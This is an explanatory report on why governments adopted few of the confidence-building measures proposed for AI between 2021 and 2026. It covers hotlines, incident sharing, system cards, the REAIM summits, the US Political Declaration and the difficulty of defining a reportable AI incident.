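# Why governments adopted so few of the confidence-building measures proposed for AI

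## What are confidence-building measures for AI, and what were governments asked to do?

A confidence-building measure (CBM) is a voluntary step that states take to reduce uncertainty about each other's capabilities or intentions without limiting their forces. Examples include a direct telephone line between two defence ministries, advance notice of a large military exercise, and an invitation to foreign officers to observe it. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Puscas 2022), a paper for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), traces the term to a 1975 conference in Helsinki, where 35 states agreed to exchange information about their military activities.

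Since 2021, researchers and AI companies have proposed confidence-building measures (CBMs) for artificial intelligence. Some proposals concern military systems, and others concern frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. Private companies build most frontier models. Governments adopted few of the proposed measures. The United States and China did not agree until September 2026 on an incident channel, through which one government tells another about a dangerous AI event.

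### How a CBM works

A government can count a rival's ships, but it cannot see what the rival's software does or what its leaders plan, so it works with a range of guesses. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023), the proceedings of a workshop hosted by OpenAI and the University of California, Berkeley, bases its case for such measures on this lack of information. AI probably makes the problem worse. *AI and International Stability* (Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, 2021), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, argues that rival militaries become harder to compare as their strength moves into software, though it accepts that AI surveillance might make military power easier to see. *New Tools Are Needed to Address the Risks Posed by AI-Military Integration* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2024)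 adds that the same general-purpose model can summarise reports or select targets, so an observer can know that a state has one and still not know much about how the state will use it.

Planners who are very unsure about a rival tend to prepare for the worse possibilities. The rival sees the preparations but not the fear behind them, so it prepares in turn. Political scientists call this the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make its rival less safe.

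A routine exchange of information, even if incomplete, narrows the range of possibilities. Regular notices establish what is normal, so that an announced movement causes no alarm and an unannounced one stands out. Shoker and colleagues also argue that if a military has already disclosed a fault in one of its systems, other states have more reason to believe it when it blames an incident on that fault. None of this helps against a state that wants a war, and Puscas notes that CBMs do not address the root causes of a conflict.

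### A false alarm at sea

Suppose two navies are shadowing each other near a disputed reef. One has installed a decision aid, a program that monitors radar tracks and radio traffic and warns the officer on watch when they look like preparation for an attack. Such programs have few real attacks to learn from, and Horowitz and Scharre warn in the CNAS paper that machine learning often performs poorly in novel conditions. One night the rival sends out a group of uncrewed boats for a test, and the aid wrongly warns that an attack is being prepared.

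Suppose first that the two states have no procedure for this. The officer has the warning, a few minutes, and a human tendency to defer to the machine. That tendency has killed people. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 civilians aboard after its Aegis air-defence system first identified the plane as military. The commander of a nearby American ship had correctly judged the plane to be civilian, Shoker and colleagues recount, but trusted Aegis over his own judgement and did not pass his view on. The officer near the reef does something milder and switches on the ship's targeting radar as a precaution. The rival now sees a ship getting ready to fire for no reason it can think of, and readies its own weapons. Puscas (2023), in *AI and International Security*, calls this inadvertent escalation: one side means its act, takes it to be harmless, and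 crosses a line that matters to the other. (Accidental escalation, by contrast, comes from a misstep or the incorrect use of a weapon.)

Suppose the two states had agreed to give notice before operating uncrewed vessels in the area and to keep a line open between duty officers. The officer checks the warning against the notice, which lists the boats and the hours of the test, and then calls. The rival's duty officer confirms the test and offers to turn the boats round while the first ship watches. Afterwards the first navy reports that its own software raised a false alarm, so that the rival does not mistake any alert it noticed for a rehearsal.

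Some invented numbers show how much the call can do. Say the officer puts the chance of an attack that night at 2% before any warning, and the aid catches 90% of real attacks but also raises an alarm on 5% of quiet nights. By Bayes' rule, the chance of an attack given a warning is

(0.02 × 0.90) / (0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.05) ≈ 27%.

Suppose also that a peaceful rival gives a satisfactory answer to 80% of calls, and that an attacker bluffs its way through 20%. A satisfactory answer then lowers the 27% to about 8%. A call that the rival ignores or answers poorly raises it to about 60%.

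A hotline is useless if an attacker can bluff over it as easily as an honest navy can explain itself, so there is reason for callers to back up what they say with actions the other side can observe, such as boats turning round. A hotline can also do harm if one side doesn't answer. In February 2023, after a Chinese balloon crossed the United States, the Chinese military refused a hotline call from the US defence secretary.

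### The difference from arms control

Horowitz and Scharre define arms control as an agreement between states to forgo researching, producing, fielding or using some weapon. If one side cheats, the honest side ends up weaker than it would have been without the deal, so these agreements usually need verification, such as inspections or observation flights. Verification is hard for AI because nobody can see a drone's programming from the outside. A CBM avoids most of this problem, since a navy that sends notices to a rival who sends none has given away only a little information and can stop. But because CBMs have no legal force, they are easy to join and easy for either side to drop in a quarrel.

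The line between CBMs and limits on armed forces is not perfectly clear. Puscas's 2024 *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, which has the same title as her first paper, sorts CBMs into measures of transparency, cooperation and constraint, and measures of constraint do restrict what armies may do. Her example is a 1999 European agreement that limits how often states may hold exercises with more than 40,000 troops, but does not limit the size of their armies.

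People also disagree about where CBMs should lead. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) describes a hypothetical path towards AI governance that begins with a joint US–Chinese declaration and other early confidence-building steps. Some states at the UN talks on autonomous weapons fear instead that CBMs will replace a binding treaty.

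### What the proposals asked for

Horowitz and Scharre wrote the first of the main catalogs, in January 2021, for states and their militaries. It predates the public excitement about chatbots and deals with weapons. It suggested that defence ministries publish their process for testing military AI, but not the results, and open talks with rival militaries about autonomous systems. Its central idea was an international autonomous incidents agreement, which would set rules for how uncrewed ships and aircraft behave near each other. The agreement would also include notice of deployments in disputed areas and possibly a hotline. The catalog also suggested that states mark their autonomous vehicles with lights or radio signals, keep them out of agreed zones, and promise that a human would decide every nuclear launch.

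Horowitz and Scharre set out the drawbacks of each idea. Helping a rival test its AI properly, for instance, also helps it field better weapons. They offered the list for further study and said they were not specifically advocating any of the measures, which should temper any complaint that governments ignored them.

The workshop hosted by OpenAI and Berkeley shifted the discussion to frontier models. Contributors to its August 2023 proceedings came from both hosts, Anthropic, Microsoft and several think tanks. The proceedings list six measures.

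| Measure | What a government would have had to do | Difficulty the participants saw |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis hotlines | Open a line for AI-related crises, or extend an existing one, and answer it | States may refuse the call |
| Incident sharing | Report dangerous failures and near misses to other states or a common body | No agreement on what counts as an incident, or on why anyone would report one |
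| Model and system cards | Publish the intended uses, limits and test results of AI systems, including those in defence | Outsiders cannot easily check the claims, and adversaries have reasons to shade them |
| Content provenance and watermarks | Label AI-generated material in diplomatic and security work | Forgers can remove or fake the marks, and states value deniability |
| Joint red teaming and table-top exercises | Probe models for dangerous behaviour together with other states, and rehearse crises | Hard to organise where trust is low |
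| Dataset and evaluation sharing | Exchange test material, for example on whether models refuse to help with weapons | Arms-export law restricts some of the content |

An evaluation, in the last row, is a structured test of a model's abilities, including dangerous ones, or its behavior. Red teaming is a less structured practice in which testers act as attackers to see what they can get the model to reveal.

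Shoker and colleagues wrote that either AI companies or governments could carry out these measures. This was realistic, since the companies had the models, but it made it less clear what governments were being asked to do. When a company publishes a system card, it is not obvious whether that counts as a CBM between states. Much of what followed was diluted adoption, which means taking up a proposal in a weaker form: by companies instead of states, among allies only, or as a statement without a procedure.

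UNIDIR's work was slower and was meant for all UN member states. In its October 2023 report, Puscas mapped the risks but expressly offered no options for CBMs yet. Ten options followed in July 2024. Governments would write national AI strategies, share good practice in testing, and send officers to regular talks on doctrine and on scenarios that might escalate. They would also explain how they review the legality of AI weapons, fund civilian safety research, and agree a code of conduct for autonomous weapons. The other options were joint declarations on high-risk uses, expert work on common safety standards, efforts against misuse, and a new UN expert group to develop CBMs further.

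Puscas asked delegates from a range of states to score each idea on the list for political acceptability, from 1 to 4. A public commitment to write a national strategy scored highest, at 3.7, and the new expert group scored lowest, at 2.5. The sample was small and the delegates were not voting on real commitments, but the measure they rated highest is one that a state can carry out alone.

Ruhl (2024), in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, made the narrowest request. Christian Ruhl, who manages a fund for reducing catastrophic risks, wrote the article for the legal website Lawfare a few weeks after American and Chinese officials met in Geneva to discuss AI. He asked the two governments either to set up an AI hotline or to agree explicitly to discuss AI incidents on their existing lines, one from 1998 and a military one from 2008. In one of his examples, which resembles the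 stand-off above, an American autonomous system malfunctions in the South China Sea and American officials want to tell their Chinese counterparts that nobody ordered its actions. He also suggested an incidents agreement, modelled on a US–Soviet one of 1971, under which each side could notify the other of major training runs (the computation that produces a model) and new AI-enabled military systems. The hotline would have needed little more than a decision and people to staff it. Notice of training runs is a much larger request, because it tells a competitor when a more capable model may be coming.

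More proposals followed, several of them quite modest. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) listed an official dialogue on military AI as an option. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026) called for regular exchanges between government technical experts that would not be treated as negotiations. In Beijing, CISS, a security-studies centre at Tsinghua University, favoured starting with misuse by non-state actors, including CBMs on AI-enabled cyber incidents. Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) urged the two governments to use their September dialogue to work out how to define urgent safety concerns.

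### The rival explanations

Governments were asked for measures ranging from a phone line to the disclosure of test results. There are eight competing explanations for why they did so little. More than one may be true, and a good explanation should also account for the partial agreements of 2026.

- The proposals were weak, because they left open what an incident was, who would run the schemes and why a state would join.
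- Rivalry between the United States and China made openness look dangerous, the more so through securitization, the presentation of an issue as a threat to survival so that exceptional measures and secrecy seem justified.
- Chip export controls, the US rules that since October 2022 have restricted China's access to advanced AI chips and the tools to make them, blocked the talks.
- The Chinese military sees transparency as a disadvantage and would have turned most of the measures down whatever Washington offered.
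- Governments did not want to share evaluation results, which can reveal strengths and weaknesses as well as dangers.
- Private companies build the frontier models, and governments had limited power to make promises on their behalf.
- The change in US policy in 2025 ended a chance of agreement that had existed until then.
- No focusing event, meaning a sudden and visible harm that draws attention to a risk and makes policy change easier, had yet forced leaders to act.

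## Were the proposals ignored, or adopted in weaker form?

By the end of 2026 there was something in the world that resembled almost every measure on the lists, but very little of it worked between rivals. In most cases companies were doing it, or allies were doing it with each other, or leaders had made a statement and set up nothing to follow it. Whether that counts as adoption depends on the standard, and four tests seem reasonable:

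- Is there a procedure, or only a statement? "Humans will stay in control" is a statement. A number to call, a form to fill in or a date to meet on is a procedure.
- Do states carry the measure out, or do companies?
- Does it reach rivals, or only allies?
- Is there evidence that anyone has used it?

If the naval officer near the disputed reef sees a false warning on the screen, a general statement gives the officer nothing to check it against. Neither a company nor an ally can say what the rival's boats are doing. And nobody knows whether a new hotline will work until the other side answers a call, which the Chinese military declined to do in February 2023.

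### The six measures for frontier models

The OpenAI and Berkeley workshop put crisis hotlines first on its list. The United States and China had no AI hotline until September 2026, when they set up an incident channel that is still too new to judge by how it has been used.

Incident sharing exists only in partial forms. Shoker and colleagues wanted a database of international security incidents caused by frontier models, possibly under a body like the national teams that respond to computer-security emergencies, but thought it could start as simply as an informal meeting between companies. Current arrangements are closer to the informal meeting. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, agreed in 2025 to tell each other about vulnerabilities and threats. The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, requires the makers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents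 to the European Commission. Neither arrangement involves states notifying each other of incidents.

Companies adopted system cards more fully than any other proposal on the list. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish a system card or model card with most major releases, and the cards usually report tests for dangerous abilities, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. The cards are public, so they reach rivals in the sense that an official in Beijing can learn as much from them as an official in Washington can.

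But these cards describe commercial products such as chatbots, so they would not help outsiders make sense of a military accident. Shoker and colleagues also wanted cards for defence models that would do this, by covering the ways operators might rely on the system too much. They gave the example of a Turkish-made Kargu-2 drone in Libya. A 2021 report to the UN Security Council described the drone as a lethal autonomous weapon deployed in combat. Specialists disputed this, partly because it is so hard for outsiders to tell what the machine did and what its operators did.

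The Group of Seven (G7), a club of rich democracies, also set up a reporting scheme. In October 2023 its members agreed on a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, under the Hiroshima process. Since February 2025 the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, has published companies' answers to a common questionnaire about how they find and manage risks. About twenty organisations answered in the first round, most of them from G7 countries. The scheme is a little closer to a CBM than a system card is, since governments wrote the code and the OECD collects the answers. But participation is voluntary, and the answers cover companies' own practices, not what governments do with the models.

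Labels for AI-generated content have gone furthest in law. China and the EU, which agree on little else about AI, have adopted similar requirements. Since September 2025, Chinese rules have required online services to put visible labels on AI-generated text, images, audio and video, and to add hidden labels to the files' metadata. The EU's AI Act requires providers to mark synthetic content in machine-readable form, and requires those who publish deepfakes to disclose them. As passed, the Act applies these requirements from August 2026.

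The workshop's participants had a different use for labels in mind. They worried about fakes in a crisis, such as the March 2022 video in which President Zelenskyy appeared to tell Ukrainian soldiers to surrender. They pointed out that a state could start labelling its own diplomatic and security material unilaterally. The EU's law exempts military, defence and national security uses, and the Chinese rules govern services offered to the public, so both leave out the material that would matter most between two governments.

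The nearest equivalent to joint red teaming is the testing that allied safety institutes have done together. The participants had also suggested adding frontier models to Locked Shields, a cyber exercise run by a NATO-affiliated centre. More than two thousand experts from 32 countries attended it in 2022. This addition would have been easy to organise, but it would have involved mostly states that already trust each other.

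Companies have done most of the sharing of datasets and evaluations. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, published tests of each other's models in August 2025. Shoker and colleagues had a good argument for governments to try this early. The useful test material in 2023 was public information that was hard to find, so sharing it revealed little. Sharing would become riskier if models began to discover new compounds.

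### The REAIM summits

The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands and South Korea began in 2023, provide the best record of what states were willing to endorse on military AI. Each summit produced a short, non-binding text.

| Summit | What the text has on CBMs | States that endorsed it at the close | States attending | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
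| The Hague, 2023 | Exchange of good practices and lessons learnt | About 60 | About 80 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, 2024 | Encourages CBMs in general, and human control of nuclear weapons | 60 | 96 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, 2026 | Lists several kinds of CBM, all voluntary | 35 | 85 | No | No |

Sources differ slightly on how many states endorsed the 2023 agreement at The Hague. Just Security's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit* gives 57, while Courthouse News gives 60 and adds that about twenty other attending states had not signed. China did sign: Just Security includes every permanent member of the UN Security Council except Russia among the 57, and RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from a Singaporean school of international studies, also lists China and the United States as endorsers. Some later coverage, including The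 Free Press Journal's *US, China Skip Joint AI Warfare Pledge As Global Divide Deepens*, mistakenly reports that China stayed out of the 2023 agreement, as it did the 2024 one.

The Call to Action from the REAIM summit (2023) invited states to write national strategies, train people and share good practices. It did not propose hotlines, notifications or site visits, and a state could endorse it without changing anything it did.

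REAIM's Blueprint for Action (2024) encouraged "trust and confidence building measures" but described none. It also called human control crucial for all actions that inform or carry out a decision to use nuclear weapons. The Japan Times (2024) reported that more than a third of attending states declined to back the document, including China, Russia and Israel. China objected mainly to the nuclear language, according to Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)*.

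Only the third text, the Pathways to Action from REAIM (2026), somewhat resembles the catalogs. It asks states to share information on their policies and on how they review weapons and assess risks. It also mentions table-top exercises, visits to facilities and crisis communication. But the wording is weak. States are to "explore" opportunities for visits where feasible and consistent with national security, and to "consider" arrangements for crisis communication. The text lists incident reporting as a domestic measure to help each state keep accurate records, and doesn't suggest that states report incidents to each other.

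The Dutch government set up an expert commission to advise the REAIM process. RSIS compared the 2026 text with the commission's five core recommendations and found that it included two: respect for law and ethics, and national policies that keep humans responsible. The text left out a binding agreement on human control of nuclear weapons, a permanent dialogue, and a network of experts to spread knowledge, each of which would have committed states to a treaty or a standing body.

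In A Coruña, 35 of the 85 attending states signed, as Capacity's *US and China snub military AI agreement at global summit* (2026) reported. About 60 had signed in Seoul, but the share of attending states that signed had already dropped there, from roughly 75% to 63%, before it dropped to 41% in A Coruña. More states joined after the summit closed. *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), from Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists 45 states, which is at most 53% of those that attended.

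Three summits are too few to show whether states sign less because the texts are more demanding or for other reasons. Yasmin Afina, a UNIDIR researcher who advised on the 2026 process, told reporters that some governments were uneasy about endorsing more concrete policies. Delegates in A Coruña also blamed uncertainty about relations between the United States and Europe, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026).

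China did not sign the Spanish text, even though the nuclear language it had objected to in Seoul had been removed. In an account included in Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*, Beijing Daily reporter Jin Liang wrote that Beijing found phrases such as "responsible use" too vague and feared that the framework would lock in a Western lead. This is one journalist's explanation, not an official one. If it is right, China objected to the vagueness of a text that some other governments found too concrete.

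The Spanish ministry's list rarely includes both sides of a rivalry, which matters more for CBMs than its length. A measure meant to stop two rivals from misreading each other does little when only one of them has agreed to it. The list includes Pakistan without India, South Korea without North Korea, Ukraine without Russia, Armenia without Azerbaijan, and Japan and the Philippines without China. The main exception is Greece and Turkey, which are both in NATO.

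### The US Political Declaration

For about a year, the United States led an effort more substantial than a summit text. It unveiled its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy at the 2023 summit in The Hague, and 32 states had endorsed the final version by 1 November that year. The Declaration lists ten measures that states should take, such as having senior officials oversee high-consequence systems, testing military AI throughout its life, and being able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

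Steene and Jenks (2023), in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, explain the Declaration paragraph by paragraph. Shawn Steene, a Pentagon official, helped develop it. The Declaration asks states to build military AI with methods and data that are transparent to "their relevant defense personnel", and Steene and Jenks explain that nobody outside a state's own defence establishment needs to be able to understand or audit them. This is sensible advice for running an army, but following it gives rival states no information.

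Two of the commitments at the end of the Declaration do involve communicating with others. Endorsing states promised to release appropriate information about how they were implementing the measures, and to keep talking to each other. According to Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024), the State Department hosted the first meeting in March 2024, with 161 participants from 60 countries, and the endorsing states, by then 54, planned three working groups chaired by Austria, Bahrain, Canada, Portugal and the United States. Then the US administration changed, and Just Security reports that the process stopped in 2025.

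In 2024 the Declaration would have passed three of the four tests, because it had a procedure, states carried it out, and they were using it. China never joined, and by the end of 2026 only the Declaration's text was left. In *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*, Lauren Kahn and Michael Horowitz, who co-wrote the 2021 CNAS catalog, suggested that the middle powers behind REAIM take over some of the Declaration's work in helping other states build expertise.

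### Nuclear weapons and advance notice

The CNAS catalog proposed that nuclear powers promise to have a human decide every nuclear launch. The United States and China, though rivals, agreed to this in a joint statement in November 2024, but the statement included no procedure.

States have been less willing to support the same idea when others wrote the text. China had turned down the Seoul Blueprint over its nuclear language two months earlier. In 2025 the UN General Assembly passed a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command systems, and RSIS notes that every nuclear-armed state voted against it or abstained.

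By the American account, President Trump and President Xi went a little further at their meeting in November 2026, agreeing that humans should be involved in military AI decisions in general, not only nuclear ones. The US Treasury secretary counted the understanding among the main achievements of Trump's trip to Asia (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). But neither government has explained how it would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

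Proposals for advance notice of autonomous deployments or major training runs fared worst. None of the three REAIM texts includes a provision for either, and neither does the Political Declaration.

### How many measures count as adopted

The table below applies the four tests to the ten measures. One row, on joint statements about high-risk uses, comes from Puscas's 2024 list for UNIDIR.

| Measure | What exists at the end of 2026 | Procedure? | Who does it | Whom it reaches | Evidence of use |
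|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis hotlines | US–China incident channel, agreed in September 2026 | Yes | States | Rivals | Too new to tell |
| Incident sharing | Reports to the European Commission, and exchange within the industry | Yes | Companies | Regulators and other companies | Little in public |
| System cards | Cards with most major releases, and Hiroshima reports | Yes | Companies | Anyone who reads them | Yes |
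| Content labels | Legal duties in China and the EU | Yes | Companies, under state rules | The public | Yes, but not between governments |
| Joint red teaming and exercises | Joint tests by allied safety institutes | Yes | States | Allies | Yes |
| Dataset and evaluation sharing | Published test material, and tests of each other's models | Yes | Companies | Other companies and the public | Yes |
| Joint statements on high-risk uses | Risk language in summit declarations, such as the one at Bletchley Park in 2023 | No | States | Rivals | Nothing to use |
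| Human control of nuclear weapons | US–Chinese statement of 2024 | No | States | Rivals | Nothing to use |
| Declarations on responsible military use | REAIM texts and the US Political Declaration | Not since 2025 | States | Mostly allies, though China endorsed the 2023 REAIM text | In 2024 only |
| Notice of tests or deployments | Nothing in the REAIM texts or the Political Declaration | No | Nobody | Nobody | No |

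The world has adopted nine of the ten proposals if any measure in the same spirit counts. The count falls to six if adoption requires a working or agreed procedure, and to two, the incident channel and the allied tests, if states must also carry out the measure themselves. Only the incident channel includes a rival state, and it has no record of use yet, so no proposal meets a standard that also requires a rival's participation and recorded use.

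Some of these scores are debatable. Chinese and European labels could count as state measures because governments wrote the rules, which would raise the count above from two to three. The incident channel could count under incident sharing as well as hotlines. Neither change would affect how steep the drop is.

If measures without a procedure also count, four involve rival states: the incident channel, the summit statements, the nuclear statement and the 2023 REAIM text. The last three are only statements. Most of the measures with working procedures are company measures or are limited to allies. Until September 2026, no measure in the table both had a procedure and included a rival government.

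### Ignored or absorbed?

People who think governments ignored the catalogs can point to that gap. The purpose of a CBM was to fill it, while system cards and content labels would have existed in much the same form even if nobody had worried about a war. The official discussions also support this view. In *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026) reviewed the intergovernmental talks of 2025 for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and found that many still focused on terminology and the main concerns, with little discussion of concrete steps.

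Governments also arguably adopted some of the measures in the catalogs. *Lessons from the EU on Confidence-Building Measures around Artificial Intelligence* (Romansky, 2025) divides CBMs into those that deal with capabilities, such as data exchanges and verification, and those that deal with behaviour, such as hotlines and regular dialogue. Romansky counted eight international initiatives on military AI and argued that their existence is itself a behavioural CBM. Officials who meet regularly learn each other's concerns and start to use the same terms, and they may find it easier to set up more practical measures later.

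This argument is right about how CBMs usually begin, but it sets a very low standard for adoption. If holding a meeting about military AI is a CBM, then governments had adopted CBMs before anyone wrote the catalogs, because states had been discussing autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014. Romansky also acknowledges that states that attend a summit don't always endorse its text, and that national security concerns limit deep cooperation between rivals.

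The dates suggest that the catalogs did not cause most of the 2023 measures. OpenAI published a system card for GPT-4 in March 2023, five months before the workshop's proceedings appeared. The White House announced a public red-teaming event in May, and Shoker and colleagues call the match with their recommendation coincidental. By the time the proceedings appeared, AI companies had also promised the White House that they would work on watermarks. China had required labels on some synthetic media since January 2023, and the European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, from April 2021, included a duty to disclose deepfakes. Shoker and colleagues acknowledge that some of their suggestions were already in development as consumer protections. They thought the remaining task was to persuade governments and companies that the same tools were useful for international security, but governments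 mostly did not adopt them for that purpose.

The case for a catalog's influence is stronger for the Political Declaration, because Horowitz, who helped write the CNAS paper, went to work on emerging technology at the Pentagon in 2022, before the Declaration was issued. But the Declaration's contents suggest that the government adopted mainly what it was already doing. Steene and Jenks trace the measure on unintended bias to the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI and note that NATO's version is very similar. For senior-level oversight, they cite the reviews in an existing Pentagon directive on autonomous weapons. The Declaration omits the ideas most particular to the CNAS paper, such as marking autonomous vehicles with lights and an agreement on incidents between them.

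The 2026 REAIM text is the other possible case of influence. Its list of exercises, visits and crisis communication resembles UNIDIR's work, and Afina, who advised on the text, came from UNIDIR. The link is still uncertain, because diplomats have used visits and exercises as CBMs since the Cold War and could have written the list without help. If the catalogs did influence the text, this was their clearest effect, but neither the United States nor China endorsed the document.

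The proposals are best described as adopted in weaker form, though much of this would have happened anyway. Companies and governments took up several of the tools, mostly to protect consumers or manage their own risks, but did not use them between rivals.

### What needs explaining

The United States and China made statements together at two meetings in 2023, on nuclear weapons in 2024, and, by the American account, again in November 2026. But apart from one round of talks in Geneva in 2024, they announced no procedure for AI between their governments until the incident channel. They had no agreed way to report an accident and no routine for testing models together or giving notice of deployments. Hostility alone doesn't explain this, since it would have stopped the statements too.

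Allies did run procedures, so the measures were feasible. But some of the cooperation among allies also weakened after 2024, when the Political Declaration's working groups stopped and fewer states endorsed the REAIM text. Rivalry with China cannot easily explain that decline on its own. The explanations therefore have to cover the long failure of Washington and Beijing to turn statements into procedures, the later decline among states that were already cooperating, and the arrival of an incident channel during that decline.

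## Were the proposals themselves hard to adopt?

One explanation is that bad design, rather than politics, kept governments from adopting the measures. On this account, the measures would have required states to announce things that nobody can count and to report events that nobody had defined. If this is right, we would expect governments to have adopted the measures that were precise and easy to carry out and rejected the vague ones, whoever was in power.

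### Software is harder to announce than tanks

The 1999 European limit on large military exercises is a precise measure because it is defined by the number of troops and, as Puscas notes, battle tanks. Even rival governments can agree on what counts as a tank, and a large exercise is hard to hide.

AI can't be counted the way missiles can. Horowitz and Scharre compare it instead to computers or the internal combustion engine, which are used everywhere. Copying a program costs almost nothing, and an update can change what a drone does overnight without changing how it looks. In Sisson's *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, an exchange between American and Chinese experts, the former Pentagon official Colin Kahl describes a "double-distinguishability problem". The same software, such as a tool for cyberattacks, is likely to sit on both civilian and military networks. Even among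 military drones, an observer can hardly tell which ones use AI. Kahl adds that enough openness to make these distinctions clear might expose weaknesses or help spies, which gives both sides a reason to refuse.

Honest disclosure is difficult too. Shoker and colleagues point out that developers often discover what a model can do only by testing it after training. A state could declare its models' abilities in good faith and be proved wrong within months, and its rival would struggle to tell the mistake from a lie. Disclosures under the treaty banning biological weapons already have similar problems. Parties are supposed to submit forms about their laboratories and research, but Puscas reports that few do so consistently, that agencies make errors when they are rushed or badly coordinated, and that scientific changes could make the forms outdated.

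These difficulties mostly concern what a system can do, but many of the proposals concerned how it behaves. Horowitz and Scharre made this point about the incidents agreement they proposed, since other navies can see whether an uncrewed boat keeps its distance even if they can't see its code. Governments neither declared their models nor agreed on rules for boats, although the invisibility of software is a good reason only for not declaring models.

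### No agreed meaning of "incident"

Shoker and colleagues could not say which events an incident-sharing scheme should cover. They suggested distinguishing the discovery that a model has a dangerous ability, such as designing a biochemical agent, from large-scale misuse, such as spreading disinformation. The word "sharing" was also imprecise. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, a set of slides from a 2026 workshop at the US standards agency, separates the continuous exchange of safety knowledge from the formal notification of a designated authority, and only notification needs a precise trigger.

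Definitions of an AI incident have multiplied since then. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes how two public collections of cases differ. The AI Incident Database includes alleged harms and near harms to people, property or the environment, while AIAAIC includes only events that become public. AIAAIC's definition would be useless for a confidential line between governments, which exists largely to pass on information that is not public.

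*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) applied an eight-step procedure, built from AI laws and from reporting rules in fields such as health and finance, to ten real incidents. Five called for international escalation and two for a milder alert. The other three were excluded, including a case of military AI targeting, because the procedure follows existing laws in leaving out military systems. A government that borrowed its definition from those laws would therefore exclude the cases that most early CBM proposals were about.

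Thresholds also differ. California's law on frontier models, SB 53, sets the threshold at more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or property losses above $1 billion. The EU's AI Act refers to serious harm to a person's health and gives no number. An EU regulation on computer failures in finance includes losses above €100,000 among its criteria. That regulation serves a different purpose, but the gap suggests how far apart two reasonable drafters could start.

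### Drafting the clause

Suppose two governments have agreed in principle to warn each other, and ask their lawyers to write the sentence that says when. A first draft might read:

> Each government will notify the other within 24 hours of learning that an AI system developed or operated in its territory has malfunctioned, escaped its operators' control or fallen into unauthorised hands, if the event has caused or could cause serious harm abroad.

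The lawyers would first disagree about severity. The false alarm near the reef hurt nobody, so a rule that requires actual harm would exclude it. A rule covering faults that "could cause" harm would include it, but also many trivial faults, and the government with more AI systems in use would have to file most of the reports. Theft raises the same difficulty. SB 53, as Gomez and colleagues note, counts the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) only once it has led to death, injury or property damage, so any warning would come after the harm.

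Attribution is a harder problem. Suppose a company in one of the two countries releases a model for anyone to download, and criminals in a third country use it to shut down hospitals in the other. The draft makes the first government responsible for reporting this, but that government would reply that it knows no more about the attack than anyone else. In *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* (2026), Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh propose limiting such a channel to technical facts and handling clearly adversarial incidents through other channels when they point to a state. That avoids arguments about blame, but in the first hours nobody may know whether a state was involved, and a state that was involved could use the channel to falsely report the incident as an accident.

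The draft's 24-hour deadline is too long to help an officer who has only minutes, but a very short deadline would produce guesses. The existing US–China defence line is even slower, since Elmgren and Koh say that setting up a call takes 48 hours' notice. The draft's deadline also runs only from when the government learns of the event, so a private developer can prevent it from ever starting by keeping quiet.

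A report about a fault in a classified decision aid reveals to a rival that the aid exists and what causes it to fail. Each government would want an exemption for its secret systems, and a broad exemption would exclude the naval case.

Better drafting could fix a good deal of this, because the first three disagreements are mostly about design. The lawyers could replace "serious harm" with a short list of events that always require a call, such as the theft of weights from an agreed class of models, or an uncrewed vessel that fires without orders. Gomez and colleagues recommend this approach, which they take from the World Health Organization's rule that states must report any case of smallpox. The clause could ask for a brief call at once and details later, and make whichever government detects the event responsible for calling. But the fourth disagreement is about trust, and no wording can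 make a government report the faults of a weapon it wants to hide.

### Which crisis should come first?

Melanie Sisson, a researcher at the Brookings Institution, argues that two governments need a way to rank possible crises before they can choose what to regulate, and that no accepted method exists. The usual method multiplies the probability of an event by its seriousness, but there is no widely accepted way to estimate the probability of any AI-powered military crisis.

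Which risk governments should address first can depend on how likely a rare disaster is. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an AI error in a nuclear warning system has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of killing 10 million people. Its expected toll is 100 deaths a year. A clash between drones with a 1 in 10 chance each year of killing 20 people has an expected toll of 2, so the nuclear error comes first. If the chance of the nuclear error is really 1 in 10 million, its expected toll falls to 1 and the drones come first. No record of past accidents can be used to determine which estimate is right.

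As alternatives, Sisson suggests counting the foreseeable scenarios for each kind of system or starting with the systems closest to deployment. She finds both imperfect because some scenarios are unforeseeable and deployment forecasts go out of date.

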